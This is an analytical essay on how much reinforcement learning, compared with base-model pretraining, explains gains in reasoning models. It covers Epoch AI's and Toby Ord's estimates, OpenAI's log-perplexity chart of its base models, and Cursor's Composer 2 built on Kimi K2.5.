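Nvidia's and Microsoft's low figures are a poor guide to o1 and o3, because both companies, like the Olmo team, first fine-tuned their models on other reasoning models' output. Epoch AI also cites a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. From this evidence, Epoch AI judged that RL for o1 and probably o3 had used less compute than the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but not many orders of magnitude less.

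Epoch AI based its prediction on that gap. A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase in a year. If the largest training runs used less than a thousand times as much compute as RL, RL would catch up with them within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected that progress in reasoning might slow at that point, but said better data and algorithms could keep it going. It also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems sooner.

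The prediction about compute has held up fairly well. In July 2025, a few months after it was made, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. SemiAnalysis's estimates of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic also support the prediction. Once RL takes a large share of the compute budget, further growth in RL compute depends on new data centres. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You calls a tenfold yearly increase in a company's computing capacity unrealistic and a fivefold one ambitious.

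A slowdown in capabilities is harder to find. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 in October 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026. OpenAI reports that its base models improved steeply in 2026, so the higher score doesn't show that RL kept improving models as much as before.

Microsoft (2026) provides more direct evidence, with RL curves for its model MAI-Thinking-1 on mathematics, programming and software repair. Microsoft says it designed the training method to produce steady log-linear gains over many thousands of steps. If each tenfold increase in compute still adds the same number of points, progress would slow when compute grows more slowly, even though RL works as well as before.

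### Nine times GPT-4o's pretraining

Epoch AI also estimated how much extra pretraining would have matched o1's improvement. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. For GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Each numbered GPT model used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, so on a logarithmic scale o1 gained nearly half a generation on this test. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training itself most likely added less than 20% to the compute.

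The factor of 9 combines the effects of RL and longer answers, and other tests give different factors. A few models determine the fitted curve. The curve also doesn't account for improvements in pretraining methods, and Epoch AI says this omission could make the estimate too low. The method also assumes that GPT-4o and o1 differ only in their reasoning training. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken.

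To separate the effect of RL from that of answer length, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It assumed that this model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 already showed about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total were a factor of 10, training and longer thinking would each contribute a factor of about 3.2. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so the half credited to training includes some of the effect of longer answers.

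### Ord's reading of the charts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* in late 2025 that scaling up RL compute improves performance much less than scaling up inference compute. He started from the two o1 charts. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but he inferred from the logarithmic scale that both axes cover almost exactly a hundredfold range, and he found a version with relative numbers that confirms it.

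Over that range, more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. He describes the RL slope as almost exactly half as steep. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. If going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, it takes 10,000 times as much RL compute.

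The figure of 10,000 is rounded. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold steps is 16.5 points per step, and at that rate a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times the compute. In the chart from the o3 launch, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps of RL, or 15.5 points per step, which implies a factor of about 7,400. Small errors in reading the slope change the factor a lot, but on any of these readings the same gain takes a far larger increase in RL compute than in inference compute.

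Ord then compares finished models at different answer lengths. On OpenAI's chart, o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. Because o3 had ten times the RL compute, he concludes that increasing RL compute tenfold improves scores about as much as increasing inference compute threefold. This agrees with the half slope, because half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 3.2. He finds that GPT-5 likewise matches o3 with about a third of the tokens, and takes this as a sign that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute, though OpenAI has not said so.

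Using Epoch AI's data, Ord plots Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it writes and finds a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The older Claude model, which had no reasoning training, lies only a little below that line, and the gap is what training added at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement comes from answers about 30 times longer. Ord concludes that most of the gain came from longer answers, while Epoch AI found a roughly even split. They differ partly because Ord compares the models at equal length, while Epoch AI credits training with everything Claude 3.7 gained without extended thinking.

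The economic part of the argument depends on RL starting small. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. For 9% more training compute, a developer gets the equivalent of three times as many tokens per answer. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by almost 10. Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap steps after GPT-5. After that, further gains would have to come mainly from longer answers, which the developer pays for each time someone uses the model.

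He also estimates that matching a full GPT generation with RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. This is the weakest number in the essay because it combines his factor of two with two earlier estimates that 100 times more training is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference, and one of those estimates comes from a study of board games.

### Objections and replies

The objection most relevant to attribution is that RL improves a model at a fixed token budget. Ord says he wrote partly in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that reasoning training makes models much better at the same answer length, and to Josh You, who expected the growth in answer length to be a one-off and further gains to come from RL. OpenAI's claim about equal latency and cost supports their side. Ord accepts that the effect exists and calls it a notable boost, but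 argues that if a tenfold increase in RL helps no more than a threefold increase in inference, longer answers still account for most of the headline gains.

Other critics argued that Ord compares the wrong things. In their view, the gains from inference scaling eventually level off, and RL raises the level at which they do. They said that no amount of extra thinking would bring GPT-4 up to GPT-5, and one asked whether Ord would expect Grok 4 before its RL to match the final version if given 100 times the inference compute. Ord replied that RL does let a model use much longer reasoning, and that he thinks most of its value lies there. But a developer who relies on this has to pay for both the training and every long answer.

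This reply concedes a good deal, because if longer reasoning helps only after RL, the gain comes from both RL and the longer reasoning. Similarly, Qwen's gain over Llama on Countdown came from both the base model and RL. The remaining dispute was mostly about economics. Ord doubts that ordinary users, who pay about a dollar a day, would accept a hundredfold rise in the cost of each question. His critic expects people to pay much more for models that can complete much longer tasks.

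A comment on *o1 a technical primer* also criticizes the charts, noting that the two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute, because a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run but not on a single answer. This doesn't undermine Ord's argument, since he compares only ratios, and the version of the charts with relative numbers shows a hundredfold range on both axes. His argument is more open to doubt because OpenAI has not explained what it counted as training compute. The charts also cover only one competition, and Ord knows of no RL curves from OpenAI for any other test.

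The slope may be shallow because answers get longer during training. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of RL steps. In the discussion of his essay, Ord and a commenter worked out that with such growth, ten times as many steps take 100 times the compute, because the answers at each step are also ten times as long. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is then half what it would be with answers of constant length.

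R1-Zero's curve fits this surprisingly well. A participant in *What is o3's base model?* read its AIME accuracy as 45% after 2,000 steps, 55% after 4,000 and 67% after 8,000, or about 11 points per doubling. Under the same assumption about length, ten times the compute allows 3.2 times as many steps, which would add about 18 points, compared with 15.5 to 16.5 on OpenAI's charts. The agreement may be partly luck, since the bases and the training recipes differ, but it suggests that Ord's slope is not specific to OpenAI. The slope also depends on the recipe. A developer that kept answers short during RL might see a steeper slope, but would lose the long reasoning that RL would otherwise have taught.

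By Ord's slopes, using ten times as much RL training and ten times as much inference compute should have added about 46 points to o1's score on AIME 2024, but the actual gain was 17 points. o1 had already scored 74.4%, so the score could rise by at most 25.6 points, which is too little to measure the effect of either change.

Uncertainty about the base model also affects Ord's estimate. If the released o3 had a newer base than o1, some of the threefold saving in tokens came from that base, and the tenfold increase in RL contributed even less than he estimates. On the launch chart, o3 roughly continues o1's line, which is what we would expect if only the amount of RL had changed. But a better base could produce the same result if its gains happened to offset diminishing returns from RL.

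## OpenAI's perplexity figures for its base models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

How much RL contributed to o3 depends partly on whether o3 had a better base model than o1. For years OpenAI published almost nothing about the quality of its base models, but in November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of their log-perplexity, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a newer internal model. The chart covers 13 models, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

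The perplexity scores measure the base models, so they exclude any gains from later RL. They are evidence about how much of OpenAI's progress since 2022 could have come from better base models, but they don't establish which base models o1 and o3 used.

### From three tokens to a score

Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). For example, if a line of code continues with three tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which here is 2.8. This means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

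If a better model gives the third token 20% instead of 10%, the average falls to 0.80. Raising the first token from 90% to 99% would lower the average by only 0.03. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from tokens that are hard to predict.

OpenAI's scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model, an improvement of 0.23 over four years. A model would improve by the same amount if it doubled the probability it gives to one token in every three and left the others unchanged. The typical probability of the actual token (the geometric mean) rises from 37% to 47%. These gains multiply across tokens, so the newer model gives a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

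### The published scores

OpenAI took the test text from its own internal codebase and kept it out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot, so the text was the same for every model. Private code is also less likely than public benchmarks to have leaked onto web pages that later became training data.

Pachocki connects the scores with what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to train that ability deliberately and build reasoning models. He reports new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the important results started when it switched to a model with a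 score of about 0.76. He does not name that model in the text.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure as a good candidate for tracking progress. He gives numbers for only some of the models, but he describes how several other points on the chart compare and quotes a Microsoft statement that indicates where GPT-5.6 Sol falls. One press account puts GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a single point.

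| Base of | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | reportedly one shared point | not given |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | similar to each other | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | roughly 0.82 | about 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | far lower than GPT-5.2 | not given |
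| Newer internal model | lower than GPT-6.2 Astra | not given |
| Unnamed model that solved open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI expects more new abilities to emerge between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would pass 50%. Pachocki says he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

The lower log-perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the jump but points out that everything about the models was improving at the same time. The model at 0.76 presumably had its own post-training, so the results could come from better RL, the new base, or RL working better on the new base. OpenAI could test this by applying the same RL recipe to both the old and new bases, as Gandhi and colleagues did with Qwen and Llama on a much smaller scale.

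### The steep fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the chart of log-perplexity against release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit.

At the earlier rate, the score falls by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, which is less than the 0.08 improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The fitted line is only an average, but it is consistent with Mowshowitz's description of a long flat stretch after GPT-4. At the later rate, the score falls by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November 2026.

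OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in computing power, and less to automation. It says AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a burst of discoveries about pretraining comparable to the recent one in mathematics.

The factor of seven is less certain than the fact that the scores fell faster. The fit has four parameters (two slopes, a starting level and a breakpoint), which is a lot for at most 13 points, and the second slope covers less than a year.

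The dates on the chart show when OpenAI released or evaluated each model, not when it finished training the base. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores about the same as GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. OpenAI could therefore train a base of that quality more than a year before its main line of models reached the same level. Part of the steep fall in perplexity reflects when OpenAI began using such bases in its regular products, perhaps because they had become cheap enough to run, rather than progress in pretraining.

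This supports Raschka, who thinks the chart confirms that pretraining kept improving but got less attention than RL. He would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute. That would show whether the 2026 models' scores come from much larger training runs or from better methods, which a plot by release date can't show.

### The limits OpenAI lists

Pachocki writes that companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because they test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. He adds that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. He still values it because past improvements brought new abilities, although nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Research on open models gives the measure some independent support, since base models that predict text better also tend to do better on benchmarks.

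The measure also misses progress outside pretraining. A chain of thought, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. This is a serious gap for a regulator who wants to know how capable a model is. But it makes the score useful for separating the base model's contribution from that of RL, since benchmark results always combine the two.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a log-perplexity above zero. Equal differences on the chart therefore need not be equally large improvements. With a hypothetical floor of 0.60, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed 21% of the avoidable error, and a step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44%. With a hypothetical floor of 0.30, the same two steps would remove 12% and 15%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in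 the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

Despite these difficulties, he wants companies to agree on a minimum log-perplexity, combined with other measurements, and not to go below it until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose an initial limit or a date. One METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking for himself, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right quantity but preferred it to compute as the basis for a limit. He thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit would miss.

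### Was the progress before 2026 almost all post-training?

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and has nearly the same score on the chart. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

The finished models improved far more than the bases' scores did. According to OpenAI figures reported in Isshiki's Japanese review *GPT-5.2登場*, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of AIME 2024, while GPT-5.2 solved all of AIME 2025. GPT-5.2's training data may have included the 2025 problems, since the competition took place in February 2025 and the data extend to August. Even so, leaked problems are unlikely to explain most of the difference, because o3 had already reached 91.6% on the 2024 competition. If the two bases are about equally good, RL and longer answers must account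 for nearly all of the gain.

#### The tokenizer

The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may be unfair to the newer model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text into tokens with a scheme called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch.

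Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and GPT-4 scores 0.91 per token, for a total penalty of 273. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary and can often cover the same text with fewer. If it uses 285, a model that predicts the file as well as GPT-4 scores 273/285, or 0.96. A newer model that scores 0.91 has a total penalty of 259, which would be 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The chart would show no change even though the base model had improved by 0.05, more than half the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

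The 5% saving is a made-up figure, and the actual saving on code may be smaller. A correction would most likely make 2023 to 2025 look less flat. It would have little effect on the fall in 2026, as long as OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout.

#### A test made only of code

A model that predicts one kind of text well may not predict another well. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures perplexity separately for different kinds of text, rather than assuming that a score on one extends to the rest. Pachocki similarly writes that, given what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their scores on code are weak evidence of their general ability.

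Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI may have improved its base models' knowledge of other languages, science or images. Perplexity on company code would hardly reflect those gains, so the flat stretch would again look flatter than it was. After GPT-5.2, the test may instead overstate improvement. Raschka gives the share of code in the training data as an example of the unglamorous work that improves pretraining. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026 to make better programming agents, perplexity would fall faster on code than on general text.

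The age of the snapshot also matters. If it contains recent code, a model with a later knowledge cutoff has an advantage, because its training data covers the same software libraries. If OpenAI's models generated some of that code, newer models trained on similar output might also predict it more easily.

#### Ord's doubt about the shape

Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

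A small test set affects the exact scores more than the comparison between models. If the sample happens to contain unusually difficult code, every model's score rises, and much of the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Selection can still bias the comparison, however. OpenAI uses this score more than any other to judge its pretraining, so its researchers will tend to keep the changes that lower it. Over many decisions, its models can become somewhat better at this test than at predicting code in general, even if no test file enters the training data. Scores on a second, unused set of files would show how large this effect is.

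#### Equal scores from different bases

Two base models with the same log-perplexity can be different models. The bases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same log-perplexity, but GPT-5.2's training data extend more than two years past GPT-4's release, so OpenAI cannot have used the GPT-4 base unchanged.

Base models with equal scores can also differ in how much compute they take to train and run. A developer can lower the loss with a larger network or more text, and can trade one for the other. In a simplified formula with invented numbers, the loss is the sum of a floor of 0.51, a size part that shrinks as the network grows, and a data part that shrinks as the amount of text grows. The size and data parts each halve when their quantity increases tenfold. If both are 0.20 for the first base model, its loss is 0.91. A second base model with half as many weights has a size part of 0.246,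 so its data part must fall to 0.154 for the same total. That takes 2.4 times as much text and 1.2 times as much training compute, but generating each token then takes about half as much compute.

Making a base model cheaper to run is an advance in pretraining that log-perplexity doesn't measure. It also makes RL cheaper, because RL consists largely of generating attempts, and halving the cost per token lets a developer afford about twice as many. OpenAI's prices suggest that these savings were substantial. GPT-5.2 launched at $14 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. But prices depend on more than the base model, so they don't show how much of the saving came from it.

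The second base might also respond better to RL, as Shen and colleagues' chess models with more pretraining did. Two bases with equal loss can therefore have the same score before RL and different scores after it. If OpenAI added the kind of mathematical text that helped Llama benefit from RL, some of the improvement during RL was due to the base.

It is also unclear where OpenAI draws the line between base training and post-training. Pachocki says new methods can blur the phases, though he thinks creating a model's abilities can still be separated from drawing them out.

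A narrower version of Mowshowitz's inference is best supported, namely that the main reason OpenAI's regular models improved between 2023 and late 2025 was not that their bases had become much better at predicting code. "Almost entirely post-training" is a stronger claim than the chart supports, because it ignores what the bases may have contributed through lower costs, other kinds of knowledge or a better response to RL.

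### The bases behind GPT-5 and GPT-6

The flat stretch fits what several outside observers believed before OpenAI published the scores. SemiAnalysis had claimed that since GPT-4o, in May 2024, OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model and deployed the result widely. GPT-4.5 fits the claim if its limited, short-lived release doesn't count as wide deployment. The chart supports the main implication, that the base models behind OpenAI's regular models changed little in quality, but it doesn't show what OpenAI attempted. The company could have trained a large base model and abandoned it, or used a new run to make a cheaper model instead of a better one.

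Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was unusual for a new generation. It argued that RL on a smaller model gave a better return at the time than scaling up pretraining again, and that OpenAI was under pressure to release quickly and could not have scaled up post-training on a larger base in time. The reported similarity of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 fits this explanation well. OpenAI had a stronger base in early 2025 but did not use one of similar quality in its main line of models until 2026.

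Some forum users had linked GPT-5 to an older model, GPT-4.1. The scores aren't enough to confirm this. A shared base would produce equal scores, but so could two separate training runs of similar quality. OpenAI could also have trained GPT-4.1's base further before building GPT-5, which could make the scores differ.

GPT-5.2 looked like a stronger candidate for a new base, but its log-perplexity remained close to GPT-4's. Isshiki reports that its knowledge cutoff moved from September 2024, the date for GPT-5.1 and earlier models in the series, to August 2025, while prices rose by about 40%. Both changes are what one would expect from a new, larger base, though GPT-5.2 came only a month after GPT-5.1. Rumours at the time connected it with a new pretraining run, but people disagreed about which of OpenAI's code names belonged to it. OpenAI may have trained an existing base on newer text, or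 built a new one that was not much better at predicting code. Anyone judging by the cutoff and price alone would probably have overestimated the change.

Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3. If GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 do share a point, the differences between them help show what post-training can do. In a review from the time, *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, he found GPT-5.4 substantially better than GPT-5.3-Codex and reported that many users thought its writing and personality had improved, but he judged that it was "not a step change in core general capabilities". New post-training on the same base could plausibly produce that result, but GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised programming model, and equal scores do not prove a shared base.

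The comparison with GPT-5.2 is harder to interpret, because the base improved and the post-training presumably changed too. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9 on its capabilities index and GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.7, but these scores don't show how much of the 3.2-point difference comes from each change.

An OpenAI product's name is not a reliable guide to its base model. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls Sol "a next-generation model", although its number suggests a small update to GPT-5.5. It also presents Terra, a model that performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI could have achieved this by using a more efficient base model, distilling a larger model, or both.

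OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but, according to press reports, kept its base model for further RL. If GPT-6.2 Astra came out of that work, the two models have the same base-model log-perplexity and differ only in post-training, so the new version number marks a new round of RL.

### Replies from other companies

Microsoft was the first large company to respond with a score of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, said that Microsoft had tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission, and measured a log-perplexity of 0.819. He called this "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so he considers the numbers directly comparable.

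He also called this a special case, because other companies have neither OpenAI's test set nor its tokenizer. He suggested they use bits per byte, which divides the total penalty for a text by the text's length in bytes rather than tokens. If the file in the tokenizer example is 1,000 bytes long, its penalty of 273 comes to 0.39 bits per byte, whether a model reads it as 300 tokens or 285. Companies would still have to agree on a test text.

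Even between Microsoft and OpenAI, the test may slightly favor OpenAI. The files come from OpenAI's codebase, and programmers at one company share habits, naming conventions and internal tools. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of that codebase, they have an advantage on the held-out files, and a tie could mean that Microsoft's base is better at general code. But if the two bases are about equally good, any large difference between the finished models must come mainly from post-training, inference compute or tools. Outsiders have rarely been able to make this kind of comparison between two closed models.

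Anthropic and Google had published no comparable scores by the end of November. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on both to do so. He thought securities law might be preventing Anthropic from publishing, since the company had recently gone public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. He also thought that releasing a score missing from its prospectus could raise legal questions. Nathan Calvin, another commentator, suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained equivalent figures, but said he had no inside information.

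PYMNTS cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low perplexity does not prove that a model is accurate. This is a fair objection to using perplexity as a measure of quality, but outsiders learn nothing from it about Gemini's base models. Mowshowitz would accept scores that are comparable only within one company, at least to begin with. Those scores would show whether a new Claude or Gemini had a better base model than the previous version or nearly the same one.

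## Cursor's Composer 2 and the base model it did not name

Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its AI code editor, released the programming model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming its base model. Users identified it within hours. The base model of Composer 2 is therefore known, unlike those of o3 and GPT-5, and anyone can download and test it.

In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the improvement over earlier Composer models to its first continued pretraining run, which it said provided "a far stronger base to scale our reinforcement learning". Continued pretraining requires an existing model, so the wording implied that Cursor had started from one, but neither the post nor Cursor's forum announcement named it. On launch day, Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) presented Composer 2 as an attempt to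 keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI.

A developer known as Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a proxy server and read the model's identifier in an outgoing request, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The identifier ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), a commentary published the day after the launch, interprets the numbers as a probable date and training step. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and quickly did the same for Composer 2.

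Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the base model within hours, which is stronger evidence than an internal label, since engineers can call a model anything. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake to leave the base model out of Cursor's post. Fynn's summary, that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", left out the continued pretraining.

Three Moonshot employees at first objected, in posts they later deleted. Yulun Du, the company's head of pretraining, pointed to the similarity of the two models' tokenizers and questioned whether Cursor was complying with the licence. The other two said Cursor had no authorisation. On 20 March, Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it was proud "to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation", in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The account added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks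 AI, a model-hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

### What the licence required

Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, with one added condition. According to a copy of the clause posted on Hacker News, a product that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

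Cursor had far fewer than 100 million users, but its monthly revenue was far above the $20 million threshold. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* puts its annualised revenue at $2 billion in February 2026, or about $167 million a month. Composer 2's interface did not mention Kimi. If only the public licence applied and Composer 2 counts as a derivative, Cursor was breaking the licence's condition. But a licensor can agree different terms with a particular customer, and neither company has published the terms of the partnership.

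### Three times the base's compute

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Robinson's estimate that Kimi K2.5 accounts for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute and Cursor's own training for the other three quarters. That means Cursor used about three times as much compute as went into the base. Because his figure is approximate, the ratio could easily be between 2.3 (if the base's share was 30%) and 4 (if it was 20%).

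The press accounts don't say whether he was counting arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money, or how Cursor divided the added compute between continued pretraining and RL. Even so, Cursor added roughly 300% of its base model's compute, far more than DeepSeek, which used about 5% of V3's compute to post-train R1-Zero and R1 together.

Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, and Composer 2 scores 61.3. If Cursor had contributed three quarters of Composer 2's ability, Kimi K2.5 should score only about 15. Later compute usually adds less than earlier compute, as in the ScaleRL runs, and Cursor's RL also depended on a model that could already program.

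Cursor released Composer 1.5 in February 2026. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2*, Cursor built it on the same undisclosed base model as Composer 1 but used 20 times as much RL compute, and post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. Composer 1.5 scored only 6.2 points higher than Composer 1 on CursorBench.

### Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 on the same tests

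*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base later in March and published scores for both models. Scores depend partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the tools' output to it. The table therefore includes both Cursor's measurements of Kimi K2.5 and the scores Moonshot reported.

| Test | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Kimi K2.5 (Cursor's harness) | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot's score) | Composer 2 |
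|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's engineers) | 38.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 | not given | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 56.9 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 40.0 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

In Cursor's harness, Composer 2 beats its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Compared with the scores Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, the gain is only 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own harness, which Kimi K2.5 had never used, so part of the 8.6-point gain may come from familiarity with the tools. Cursor's researchers describe the two models as performing similarly on SWE-bench Multilingual.

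The largest gain is on CursorBench, the test closest to Cursor's training. It uses real requests from the company's engineers. Its reference solutions change a median of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the SWE-bench tests, and its instructions are much shorter than theirs. Cursor argues that CursorBench reflects real work better than public tests do, and that private tasks can't have leaked into training data. But outsiders can't check the result, and a company that uses a test throughout development will tend to favour choices that raise its score on that test.

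In its launch post, Cursor attributed Composer 2's gains over earlier Composer models to continued pretraining, but it had also changed the base model. Kimi K2.5 came out three months after Composer 1, so it cannot be the base that Composer 1 and 1.5 shared. The table also shows that Kimi K2.5 scored within a point of Composer 1.5 on the two public tests before Cursor trained it.

*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* suggests that RL alone was reaching diminishing returns by Composer 1.5, because CursorBench scores rose 6.2 points from Composer 1 to 1.5 and 17.1 points from 1.5 to 2. That inference is uncertain because the base model also changed between 1.5 and 2. SWE-bench Multilingual shows the opposite pattern, with gains of 9.0 points and then 7.8.

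Kimi K2.5 is a base model only in a loose sense, because its public weights are those of a model that has already been post-trained. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* found no weights for the version before post-training. If Cursor started from the public weights, the difference between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 measures what Cursor added, but the "base" already includes some of Moonshot's post-training.

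### How much came from continued pretraining

Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a mixture of mostly code. It spent most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the sequence length to 256,000, and finished with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning on programming tasks. The loss on Cursor's private codebase fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training. Cursor doesn't list benchmark scores for the model at this point, so readers can't tell how much of the gains in the table came from continued pretraining and how much came from RL.

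Cursor's best evidence on the question comes from a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Cursor gave it three different amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each version on the same small dataset, and then ran the same RL on each. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. This agrees with the earlier results for Llama and the chess models.

The experiment compared only three versions, so it shows little more than the direction of the effect. It compared rewards after a fixed number of steps, so it is also unclear whether the extra training helped the model improve faster or just gave it a higher start. To measure the effect on Composer 2, Cursor would have to run the same RL directly on Kimi K2.5, without the continued pretraining.

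Loss was not the deciding factor when Cursor chose its base. It compared three open models:

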